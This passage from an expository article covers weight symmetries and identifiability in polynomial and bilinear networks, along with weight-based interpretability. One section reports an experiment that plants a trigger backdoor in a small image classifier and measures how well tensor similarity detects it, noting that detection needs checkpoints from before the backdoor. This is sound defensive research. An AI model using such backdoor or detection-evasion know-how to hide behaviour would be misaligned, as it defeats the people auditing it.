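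When all the signs are positive, J is the identity and Q can be any orthogonal matrix. Take f(x) = x₁² + x₂², whose incoming weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rotate them to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6):

(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² + (−0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂)² = x₁² + x₂²

The first square contributes 0.96x₁x₂ and the second contributes −0.96x₁x₂, so the mixed terms cancel. Any other angle works too. The function is the squared distance from the origin, which is the same in every direction, so it doesn't uniquely determine the two incoming weight vectors.

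When the signs are mixed, the matrices Q form an indefinite orthogonal group. For example,

(1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂)² − (0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂)² = x₁² − x₂²

These matrices can have arbitrarily large entries, unlike orthogonal matrices, whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. The incoming weights can therefore grow without limit while the output weights stay at 1 and −1.

If the rows of W are linearly independent, the only changes that preserve the function are replacing W with QW, where QᵀJQ = J, and reordering or rescaling the units. The function determines the symmetric matrix M = WᵀJW, which has rank n. Any other n-unit network with the same M has incoming weights that span the same space, so its weight matrix is QW for some invertible Q. By Sylvester's law of inertia, it has the same number of positive and negative signs, so we can order its units to give the same J. Then Wᵀ(QᵀJQ − J)W = 0,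 and because the rows of W are independent, QᵀJQ = J. The matrices Q form a family of dimension n(n − 1)/2, in addition to the n dimensions of rescaling.

### Why the rotation is not an intertwiner

An intertwiner needs a partner B that works whatever the output weights are. Rotating (z₁, z₂) as above and then squaring gives (0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂)² in the first coordinate, which contains 0.96z₁z₂. No linear combination of z₁² and z₂² contains such a term, so no B exists. The term cancels in f only because the two output weights are equal. With output weights 1 and 2, the same rotation gives

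(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² + 2(−0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂)² = 1.64x₁² − 0.96x₁x₂ + 1.36x₂²

instead of x₁² + 2x₂². That network has a one-dimensional family of its own, but it consists of different matrices. In general, with the output weights held fixed, Q must satisfy Qᵀ diag(a) Q = diag(a), where diag(a) has the output weights on its diagonal.

Here the choice of Q depends on the output weights, so this is consistent with the earlier result that a fixed pair of matrices preserving the function for all weights must come from an intertwiner. This freedom also differs from the freedom that duplicate units give, which exists only for a set of weights of measure zero.

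Squared ReLU networks with generic weights do not have these extra symmetries. The activation's second derivative jumps where a unit switches on, so we can locate each unit's hyperplane from the network's function. On inputs that activate every unit, however, the network is purely quadratic, so we could not distinguish the original weights from rotated ones using data from that region alone.

### How a second output or a third power removes the freedom

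Two outputs share the same incoming weights, so a change to those weights has to preserve both outputs. If the outputs are x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + 2x₂², the rotation above preserves the first but not the second.

To see this in general, let W be square and invertible, and let D₁ and D₂ be the diagonal matrices of output weights for the two outputs. The function determines M₁ = WᵀD₁W and M₂ = WᵀD₂W. If D₂ is invertible,

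M₂⁻¹M₁ = W⁻¹D₂⁻¹D₁W

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the ratios of each unit's two output weights, and its eigenvectors are the columns of W⁻¹. When all the ratios differ, each eigenvector is unique up to scale, so the function determines W up to the order and scale of its rows. When two units have the same ratio, we can still mix their rows of W without changing the function.

A cubic network with one output constrains its incoming weights as a quadratic network with several outputs would. The derivative of a_i(w_i·x)³ in a direction v is 3a_i(w_i·v)(w_i·x)². Differentiating a cubic network therefore gives a quadratic network with the same incoming weights and with output weights that depend on v, so different directions can give different quadratic outputs. For x₁³ + x₂³, the derivatives along the two axes are 3x₁² and 3x₂², and a 45-degree rotation of the incoming weights would change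 both.

### Rank-one tensors and Kruskal's theorem

Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, describe these networks using tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a matrix is a tensor with two. A rank-one tensor has entries that are products of one factor per index. Expanding a unit's contribution u(w·x)^r, where u is now its vector of outgoing weights, gives terms with coefficients

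u_k w_{j₁} w_{j₂} … w_{j_r}

These are the entries of a rank-one tensor that is symmetric in every index except k, the output index. The whole network corresponds to the sum of n such tensors, and finding equivalent weights means finding another way to write the same sum. (A bilinear unit, which multiplies two different linear maps, contributes a similar term with two different vectors in place of the repeated w.)

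For one quadratic output, the tensor is the matrix M. A symmetric matrix of rank two or more can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. A second output or a third power gives the tensor a third index, and decompositions of tensors with three or more indices are often unique.

Joseph Kruskal proved a condition for uniqueness in 1977. It uses the Kruskal rank of a list of vectors, which is the largest k such that every k of them are linearly independent. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have Kruskal rank 2, because any two of them are independent. The vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) have ordinary rank 2 but Kruskal rank 1, because the first two are proportional.

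In plain terms, Kruskal's theorem says that a sum of rank-one tensors has only one decomposition, up to order and scale, if the vectors in it are independent enough for the number of terms. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, apply a version for any number of indices. If k_in and k_out are the Kruskal ranks of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors, the weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling when

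k_out + r k_in ≥ 2n + r

with k_in at least 2 and k_out at least 1. For two quadratic units with independent incoming weights and one output, the left-hand side is 1 + 4 = 5 and the right-hand side is 6, so the condition just fails. With two outputs and independent outgoing weights, the left-hand side is also 6 and the condition holds.

The running example of Usevich and colleagues has this form, with three inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and r = 2:

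y = u₁(w₁·x)² + u₂(w₂·x)²

The weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling if w₁ and w₂ are linearly independent and u₁ and u₂ are too. Almost all weights satisfy both requirements.

When r is at least 2n − 1, Kruskal's condition holds whenever no two incoming weight vectors are proportional and no outgoing vector is zero. Uniqueness always requires these two properties, because we could merge two units with proportional incoming vectors, or change the incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing vector is zero. So at these powers, a network with one hidden layer has extra freedom only if some of its units are redundant or unused.

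### How wide the hidden layer can be

For generic weights, a Kruskal rank is as large as the dimensions allow. With d inputs, n hidden units and m outputs, k_in is the smaller of n and d, and k_out is the smaller of n and m. Usevich and colleagues therefore obtain the condition

r ≥ (2n − min(n, m)) / (min(n, d) − 1)

for n and d of at least 2. When it holds, almost all weights are unique up to the intertwiner group. Treating a bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1 leads to a similar condition for networks with biases.

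Consider a quadratic block with input and output width d, as in a transformer. If n is larger than d, the condition becomes 2(d − 1) ≥ 2n − d, or

n ≤ (3d − 2)/2

For d = 512, the usual hidden width of 4d is 2,048, but the condition guarantees uniqueness only up to 767 hidden units.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so its failure at 4d doesn't show that a block of that width has extra symmetries. Usevich and colleagues point to stronger theorems for generic weights. For r = 2, these cover hidden widths up to d(d − 1)/2, or 130,816 for d = 512, when the output is at least as wide as the hidden layer. This limit can't be raised much, because squares of linear functions of d inputs span a space of dimension d(d + 1)/2. With more hidden units than that, the squares are linearly dependent, so we can change the outgoing weights without changing the output.

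This stronger result does not apply to a transformer block, which narrows from 4d back to d. But at d = 512, the output has about 67 million polynomial coefficients, while the weights have about 2.1 million dimensions after we subtract the rescalings. With so many more coefficients than dimensions, uniqueness is plausible at the usual width, although neither result proves it.

### Testing for extra freedom by counting dimensions

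Kileel and colleagues give a numerical test for a particular architecture. The polynomials that the network can compute with different weights form a function space. The dimension of this space equals the rank of the Jacobian at almost all weights, where the Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the polynomial's coefficients with respect to the weights.

The rotation of x₁² + x₂² shows how the test works. Fix both output weights at 1, and let w_ij be the weight from input j to unit i. The coefficients of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² are

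w₁₁² + w₂₁², 2(w₁₁w₁₂ + w₂₁w₂₂) and w₁₂² + w₂₂²

Starting from w₁₁ = w₂₂ = 1 and w₁₂ = w₂₁ = 0, small changes δ_ij in the weights change these coefficients by about 2δ₁₁, 2(δ₁₂ + δ₂₁) and 2δ₂₂. The Jacobian therefore has rank 3, although there are four weights. The coefficients stay the same to first order when δ₁₁ = δ₂₂ = 0 and δ₁₂ = −δ₂₁, which is an infinitesimal rotation.

For a whole network, we compare the rank with the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit can be rescaled in one dimension. If the two are equal, a generic function has only finitely many sets of weights up to reordering and rescaling. If the rank is lower, the weights can also vary continuously in other ways without changing the function. The table shows the dimensions Kileel and colleagues computed and the lowest power that satisfies the condition of Usevich and colleagues for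 every pair of consecutive layers.

| Layer widths, from input to output | Weights minus rescalings | Dimension, r = 2 | Dimension, r = 3 | Dimension, r = 4 | Lowest r satisfying the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 2 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 2, 3 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 22 | 16 | 21 | 22 | 4 |

In the first row, the missing dimension at r = 2 is the one-dimensional family of matrices Q. The second row falls short at r = 2 and r = 3 because two quadratic polynomials in two variables have only six coefficients between them, and two cubic ones have eight, which is too few to determine nine dimensions of weights. In all four rows, the condition first holds at the power where the dimension reaches its full value, so the condition could not be any weaker for these small networks.

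For one hidden layer and one output, the Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem gives the dimension in every case. It is the smaller of nd and the number of coefficients, with a few exceptions. One family of exceptions is r = 2 with n from 2 to d − 1, where the dimension is nd − n(n − 1)/2. The n(n − 1)/2 subtracted here comes from the matrices Q.

Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, list the other four: r = 3 with five inputs and seven units, and r = 4 with three inputs and five units, four inputs and nine units, or five inputs and fourteen units. With r = 4, three inputs and five units, the weights have 15 dimensions after rescaling and the output polynomial has 15 coefficients, but the set of functions the network can represent has a lower dimension, so some continuous freedom remains. A higher power usually removes the extra freedom if it is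 high enough for the width.

The test detects only continuous freedom in the weights, so a network that passes it may still have several inequivalent sets of weights that compute the same function. ReLU networks have an analogous quantity, functional dimension, but it can vary between regions of weight space.

### From two layers to many

If two consecutive layers of a deep network have extra freedom, the whole network has it too. Usevich and colleagues prove a partial converse, which they call the localization theorem. They treat each hidden layer and the next layer as a separate small network, with an input width equal to the smallest width up to that point, because an earlier narrow layer restricts what later layers receive. If a generic function of each small network has only finitely many sets of weights, up to reordering and rescaling, the same is true of the deep network.

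If a network's widths never increase and are all at least 2, an exponent of 2 in every layer is enough to pass this check. With a single output, the last hidden layer needs an exponent of at least 3, which again rules out the rotation.

Finitely many can still mean more than one. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two outputs:

(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)²

One network squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and difference of the results, and squares again. Another starts by squaring x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Half the sum of these squares is x₁² + x₂² and half their difference is 2x₁x₂. After squaring again, the network outputs the first result, and also the first minus the second:

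(x₁² + x₂²)² − 4x₁²x₂² = (x₁² − x₂²)²

The first-layer weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one network and (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the other, so reordering and rescaling can't turn one into the other. Yet each pair of consecutive layers, taken alone, has unique weights.

Usevich and colleagues conjecture that such cases do not occur for generic weights. Massarenti and Mella prove this when there are at least two outputs, every earlier layer has width at least 2, and each hidden layer of width n uses a power of at least 2n − 1.

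Earlier proofs needed much higher powers. They rely on a 1979 theorem of Newman and Slater, which says that the r-th powers of k polynomials are linearly independent if no two of the polynomials are proportional and r > k(k − 2). Suppose that two networks compute the same output:

a₁p₁^r + … + a_n p_n^r = b₁q₁^r + … + b_n q_n^r

The p's and q's are the inputs to the last activation, written as polynomials in x. We move everything to one side and combine proportional terms. If r is high enough, the remaining powers are linearly independent, so all their coefficients must be zero. So if no two p's are proportional, each p_i with a non-zero coefficient must be proportional to one of the q's. The same argument then applies to the previous layer.

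Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* that a high enough power always exists when the layers have width at least 2. For networks of constant width d, their bound is r > 6D² − 6D + 1, where D = 2d − 1. At width 10, this bound requires a power above 2,053, whereas Massarenti and Mella's result requires a power of only 19.

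### Polynomials with more than one term

A polynomial with several terms often has no intertwiners except permutations, but at low degree it can still have extra freedom. For example, σ(z) = z² + z allows only λ = 1, for the same reason as GELU and SiLU. Nevertheless,

1.96 σ((3x₁ + 4x₂)/7) + 0.04 σ(4x₁ − 3x₂) = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂)

On the left-hand side, the quadratic terms add up to x₁² + x₂² and the linear terms to x₁ + x₂. The units are rotated as before, and each is then rescaled to restore the linear part. Almost any other angle also gives an equivalent network, so the equivalent weights form a continuous family, even though the intertwiner group for two units has only two members.

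This freedom disappears for almost all polynomials of high degree. In *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) conjecture an analogue of Newman and Slater's theorem. If σ is a generic polynomial of high enough degree, then σ(p₁), …, σ(p_k) should be linearly independent whenever the p's are distinct and non-constant. The p's may be proportional, so σ(p) and σ(2p) would be independent, which would rule out rescaling. Kohn and colleagues prove enough of the conjecture to settle identifiability for networks with one hidden layer. For deep networks, they report that earlier work by Shahverdi and co-authors showed only that a generic function has finitely many sets of weights.

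Chang and Hendi (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree*, then proved a version for networks of any depth. Let D be the largest width before the output, and let σ be a generic polynomial with σ(0) = 0 and degree at least 10D² − 9D + 4. The weights are then unique up to reordering exactly when no unit is inactive or redundant. The required degree is 26 for D = 2 and 914 for D = 10.

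Polynomials can approximate any continuous activation on a bounded range, which is one reason to study them. But uniqueness for generic polynomials does not carry over to GELU. Because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, it satisfies

σ(2p) − σ(−2p) − 2σ(p) + 2σ(−p) = 0

for every polynomial p. A polynomial with the same property would violate the independence that the proof needs, so the word "generic" excludes it, however high its degree.

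Skip connections can also remove symmetries. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) studies networks in which each layer computes x + σ(Wx + b). Reordering or rescaling the activations no longer preserves the function, because the skip connection carries x unchanged. For a generic activation of degree at least 5, almost every set of weights is the only one that computes its function. For σ(z) = z^r with r at least 3, the only remaining symmetries are sign flips of a unit's incoming weights and bias, and these exist only when r is even. These minimum degrees do not depend on width or depth. The hidden units of a transformer's MLP block keep their symmetries, because the skip connection runs around the whole block.

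## What do a bilinear layer's weights determine?

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without an activation on its gate:

y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

L and R are the weight matrices of the two branches, which now play the same role, and D is the down-projection. Each hidden unit has a row l of L, a row r of R and a column u of D. It adds (l·x)(r·x)u to the output, which is quadratic in x.

### The freedom of each unit

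Three kinds of change preserve the function for all weights:

- multiplying l by a and r by b, and dividing u by ab, for any non-zero a and b
- swapping l and r
- reordering the units

Each unit therefore has two continuous dimensions of rescaling, compared with one in SwiGLU, and can swap its rows independently of the other units.

To see that nothing else works for all weights, let p = Lx and q = Rx take any values, and allow each branch to mix the two. Row i of the intertwiner equation is then

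(α·p + α′·q)(β·p + β′·q) = B_i1 p_1q_1 + … + B_in p_nq_n

The left-hand side is a product of two linear functions, so its symmetric matrix has rank at most 2. On the right-hand side, every non-zero B_ij adds 2 to the rank, because p_j and q_j appear in no other term. Row i of B therefore has at most one non-zero entry, and it has at least one because B is invertible. The equation becomes (α·p + α′·q)(β·p + β′·q) = B_ij p_jq_j for a single j. The right-hand side is zero only where p_j = 0 or q_j = 0, so one factor on the left must be a multiple of p_j and the other a multiple of q_j.

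The same reasoning applies to a single unit. If the unit is not zero everywhere, its output is zero exactly where l·x = 0 or r·x = 0, and these hyperplanes determine l and r up to order and scale. Once l and r are chosen, the unit's function determines u. The function does not determine the length or sign of l or r, whereas a SwiGLU unit's function does determine the length and sign of its gate row.

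### The symmetrised tensor

Output k of the whole layer is the sum of T_kij x_i x_j over all pairs of inputs i and j, where

T_kij = D_k1 L_1i R_1j + … + D_kn L_ni R_nj

T is a tensor with one output index and two input indices. It still contains more than the function does. Take one unit with l = (1, 2), r = (3, 1) and u = 1:

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

Its matrix lrᵀ has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Swapping l and r transposes the matrix, giving rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), but the function depends only on the sum 1 + 6 = 7. Averaging each entry with its mirror image removes the difference:

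S_kij = ½(T_kij + T_kji)

Both versions now have rows (3, 3.5) and (3.5, 2).

Two bilinear layers agree on every input exactly when they have the same S, even if they have different numbers of hidden units. The averaging discards an antisymmetric matrix A for each output, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Because xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, so

xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx

and it must be zero. S therefore determines the function. Conversely, the function determines S through its values at the coordinate vectors e_i and their sums:

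S_kii = y_k(e_i) and 2S_kij = y_k(e_i + e_j) − y_k(e_i) − y_k(e_j)

For a layer with 512 inputs, 131,328 test inputs are enough to determine every entry of S. If the layer has biases, we can again treat them as weights on a constant input, and S then also contains the linear and constant terms.

### One function, different units

S need not determine the hidden units. The simplest example is

x₁² − x₂² = (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂)

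The left-hand side uses two units, each with l = r, and the right-hand side uses one. More generally, writing l and r for the numbers l·x and r·x,

lr = ((l + r)² − (l − r)²)/4

so any bilinear unit can become two squared units with opposite outgoing weights. This identity also explains the indefinite rotations of quadratic networks. Doubling x₁ + x₂ and halving x₁ − x₂ preserves their product, and rewriting the result as squares gives the earlier example with coefficients 1.25 and 0.75.

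For a layer with one output, the eigenvalues of S determine the smallest number of units needed to compute that output. Each unit contributes at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so a matrix with three positive eigenvalues and one negative one needs at least three units. Three are enough, because one of them can produce the negative square along with a positive one.

Two units with the same outgoing column can also exchange parts of their rows. For every number t,

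x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = (x₁ + tx₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − tx₂)

If the outgoing columns were different, say u and u′, this change would add tx₂x₃(u − u′) to the output, so it would not preserve the layer's function.

### When the units are unique

Each unit contributes its outgoing column times a symmetric matrix of rank at most 2, and splitting a tensor into such terms is called a block-term decomposition. Kruskal's theorem does not apply if we write each unit as two squares, because the two squares share an outgoing column. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, restate an earlier theorem of De Lathauwer's that treats each pair of squares as one block. By that theorem, the decomposition is unique if no two outgoing columns are proportional and all 2n rows of L and R are linearly independent.

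An example with two outputs shows why:

y₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and y₂ = x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄

Let S₁ and S₂ be the symmetrised matrices of the two outputs. Then S₂⁻¹S₁ is diagonal with entries 1, 1, ½ and ½. Each unit produces a double eigenvalue, equal to the ratio of its two outgoing weights. The two eigenspaces are the plane of x₁ and x₂ and the plane of x₃ and x₄. Only the first unit is active on the first plane, so the unit's function on that plane determines its two rows.

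Independence requires 2n to be at most the input width, so at width 512 the theorem covers at most 256 hidden units. A block version of Kruskal's condition, which Domanov and De Lathauwer also quote, raises the limit to 510 if the outgoing columns are independent and the weights are generic. Both limits are far below the usual 2,048 hidden units.

A more general theorem covers layers of the usual width. In *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023) consider sums of terms from an N-dimensional family in an E-dimensional tensor space. If the family has enough symmetry, as the family of bilinear units does, then for any number of terms up to E/N − N, the set of such sums has the full dimension expected from counting parameters. For layers with at least two outputs, an earlier result by Massarenti and Mella then implies that a generic sum has a unique decomposition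 if it has at least one term fewer than this limit.

With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a bilinear unit has 1,536 weights. Subtracting its two rescalings leaves N = 1,534 dimensions. S has E = 67,239,936 independent entries. The bound is about 42,000 units, so for almost all weights, a layer of 2,048 units determines every unit up to swaps, rescaling and order. For quadratic units, N is 1,023 and the bound is about 64,700, so a quadratic block with 2,048 units is also generically unique.

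The theorem assumes that the function is known exactly. If two trained units have nearly parallel outgoing columns, then u − u′ is small, and exchanging parts of their rows barely changes the output. Measurements with limited precision may then fail to determine the units, even if the exact function does. The theorem also gives no method for finding them.

### Eigenvectors for one output direction

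S can show which inputs raise a given output without anyone having to find the units. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, choose a direction c in the output space, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5, and combine the symmetrised matrices:

Q = c₁S₁ + … + c_mS_m

Q is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors v_i of length 1 with real eigenvalues λ_i. With d inputs, the output along c is

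c·y = xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²

There are no cross terms, and the eigenvalues rank the eigenvectors by importance. Because Q depends only on S, all sets of weights that compute the same function give the same eigenvectors, apart from their signs and any rotation among eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues.

For a single unit with outgoing weight 1, the non-zero eigenvalues are (l·r ± ‖l‖‖r‖)/2. In the example with l = (1, 2) and r = (3, 1), they are about 6.04 and −1.04. At x = (1, 1) the output is 12. The first eigenvector contributes 12.01 and the second contributes −0.01.

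Pearce and colleagues tested the method on small classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each had an embedding matrix, one bilinear layer and an output matrix. Many of the leading eigenvectors looked like parts of digits when drawn as images. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by 0.01%. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), kept ten per digit and lost less than 1% in accuracy.

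The leading eigenvectors were also consistent across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, and the similarity was generally higher for larger models. Classifiers trained without added noise showed overfitting in their eigenvectors, which put weight on pixels at the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. The researchers used these eigenvectors, without running the model, to design patterns that caused misclassification when added to the edges of images.

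### The choice of inner product

The function alone does not determine these eigenvectors. "Perpendicular" and "length 1" have a meaning only after we choose an inner product on the input space, and a different choice gives different eigenvectors:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

x₁x₂ = ⅛(2x₁ + x₂)² − ⅛(2x₁ − x₂)²

The first line is the eigenvector decomposition in the coordinates (x₁, x₂), and the second is the one in (2x₁, x₂). Only the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues stay the same under every invertible change of coordinates.

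This ambiguity affects the MNIST classifiers. Multiplying the embedding matrix on the left by any invertible matrix G, and L and R on the right by G⁻¹, preserves the classifier's function. Unless G is orthogonal, it generally changes the eigenvectors and the images they produce. The agreement between runs is therefore evidence that training produced similar embeddings, up to rotation, as well as similar functions. Computing the eigenvectors in pixel space would remove the dependence on G. In a transformer, RMSNorm divides by a multiple of the residual stream's length. Once L and R absorb the gains, this length gives a natural inner product, which rotations of the residual stream preserve.

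### Eigenvectors in language models

For language models, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on children's stories, they studied a feature that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good". It depends mainly on products between input features for negation and those for negative sentiment, so both must be present for it to activate.

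The feature's matrix Q has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. We would expect opposite signs and similar sizes from a product of two roughly perpendicular directions, since lr is a difference of two squares. A drawback of the method is that the eigenvectors of such a product combine the negation and sentiment directions, which l and r keep separate. The two outlying eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

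The researchers said they had cherry-picked this example, but they also measured many features in three bilinear transformers, the largest with 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, one eigenvector predicted its strength with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features.

These numbers depend heavily on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the mean correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, but lowered the reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. The simple structure therefore depends partly on which output directions are chosen. The autoencoder also needs data, so in deep models the method does not work from the weights alone.

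*Weight-based Decomposition* applies the method to two layers by using each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first, but the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) instead finds simple structure across a whole stack of bilinear layers, so far in small models.

### A similarity measure that ignores the choice of weights

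S also gives a way to compare two layers without matching their hidden units. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define the similarity of two layers with symmetrised tensors S and S′ as

sim(S, S′) = ⟨S, S′⟩_M / √(⟨S, S⟩_M ⟨S′, S′⟩_M)

where M specifies the inner product. Their main choice of M makes ⟨S, S′⟩_M the average dot product of the two layers' outputs when the inputs are independent standard normal variables. For layers without biases, this average is the sum over all outputs k of

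2⟨S_k, S′_k⟩ + tr(S_k) tr(S′_k)

Here ⟨S_k, S′_k⟩ multiplies corresponding entries and adds the products, and tr adds the diagonal entries of a matrix. The functions x₁² and x₂², for example, have similarity 1/3, because the formula gives 0 + 1 for the pair and 2 + 1 for each function with itself. We can also compute the average directly from the weights, as a sum over pairs of units, one from each layer:

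(u·u′)[(l·l′)(r·r′) + (l·r′)(r·l′) + (l·r)(l′·r′)]

Swapping rows, rescaling or reordering units leaves this sum unchanged. The similarity equals 1 exactly when one layer's function is a positive multiple of the other's, so it does not depend on the overall size of the output or on which weights implement the function.

For deeper networks, the calculation symmetrises each layer separately, because symmetrising the whole network's tensor would take too much computation. This can miss equivalences that involve several layers. Suppose one network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and squares the result, while another squares x₁ and x₂ and multiplies the squares. Both compute x₁²x₂², but the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of 0.

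Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether the measure could detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. They trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. For each measure, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change in training data and subtracted the average for checkpoints on opposite sides. A larger difference means the measure separates the two groups more clearly.

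| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images worked best but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without any images and showed which output it affected most, but it needed checkpoints from before the backdoor, which someone who receives only the finished model would not have.

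A second test used grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and generalises only much later. The researchers trained a bilinear layer with 64 hidden units to add numbers modulo 113, on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Tensor similarity divided the checkpoints into three groups, corresponding to initialisation, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed that the function kept changing after the layer reached perfect accuracy on the held-out pairs.

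Real inputs are rarely independent normal variables, so the researchers also compared tensor similarity with the similarity of outputs under nine input distributions. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight of them. It was 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always −10, probably because weights that hardly affected the outputs on that data still counted toward tensor similarity.

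### The cost of using bilinear layers

These methods need a layer whose output is a low-degree polynomial, but most deployed language models use SwiGLU or another non-polynomial activation. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) lists only three substantive works on interpretability.

Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers seems to hurt performance only slightly, at least at modest scale. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer language models with about 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, which reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same (1.337 and 1.336). *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (Riggs, 2026) found almost no difference between the two layers in models with about 500 million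 parameters. Making the attention polynomial as well required about 4% more data. These models are much smaller than leading language models, so the comparison could change at larger scales.

A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x, whatever weights it learns, because (−l·x)(−r·x) = (l·x)(r·x). Adding biases removes this restriction. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained layers without biases to find the second-largest of four numbers. Accuracy levelled off at around 50% or lower when the inputs were symmetric about zero, compared with over 90% on the other input distributions.

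An existing SwiGLU model can also be made bilinear. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually reducing the slope β of its gates to zero, which makes the gates linear. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had kept SwiGLU. However, converting a model changes its function, so an exact analysis of the bilinear version is only indirect evidence about the original.

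*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies bilinear layers to a model's activations instead of replacing its MLPs with them. The autoencoder's weights describe the geometry of those activations, but not how the model's MLP weights produce them.

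## Do these groups account for all weights that compute the same function?

Every intertwiner gives equivalent weights, but two equivalent sets of weights may differ in some other way. It helps to separate three claims:

- An intertwiner preserves the network's function.
- For almost all weights, intertwiners produce every equivalent set of weights.
- For all weights without exception, intertwiners produce every equivalent set of weights.

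An intertwiner preserves the function by definition, but for every activation, some weights compute the same function without being related by these groups. For almost all weights of a single GELU, SiLU, SwiGLU or ReLU layer, the groups do account for all other weights that compute the same function. This is not true for ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers.

### Redundant units

The simplest exceptions involve units that a smaller network could do without. In

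y = 3σ(2x + 1) + 0σ(7x − 4)

the second unit contributes nothing, so 7 and −4 could be any numbers. A unit whose incoming weights are zero, such as 5σ(0x + 2), contributes only a constant, which an output bias could supply instead. Duplicate units, described earlier, are another exception. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* notes that these freedoms exist for almost any activation. For ReLU, units also count as duplicates if one's incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of the other's:

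3 max(0, 2x + 1) + 4 max(0, 4x + 2) = 11 max(0, 2x + 1)

Each of these cases requires some weights to be exactly zero or exactly proportional, so together they have measure zero.

### One hidden layer with a smooth activation

Consider a SiLU layer in which every unit has non-zero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two units have incoming weights and biases that are equal or opposite. Suppose a second layer with the same number of units computes the same function. We can find how the two layers differ by allowing complex inputs.

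SiLU is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = iπ, where i is the square root of −1, the denominator is zero because e^(−iπ) = −1. SiLU therefore becomes infinite at iπ, and also at every other odd multiple of iπ. Now subtract one layer from the other. Units with equal or opposite incoming weights and biases combine, since

u SiLU(z) + u′ SiLU(−z) = (u + u′) SiLU(z) − u′z

What remains is an equation of the form

c₁ SiLU(w₁·x + b₁) + c₂ SiLU(w₂·x + b₂) + … + (a linear function plus a constant) = 0

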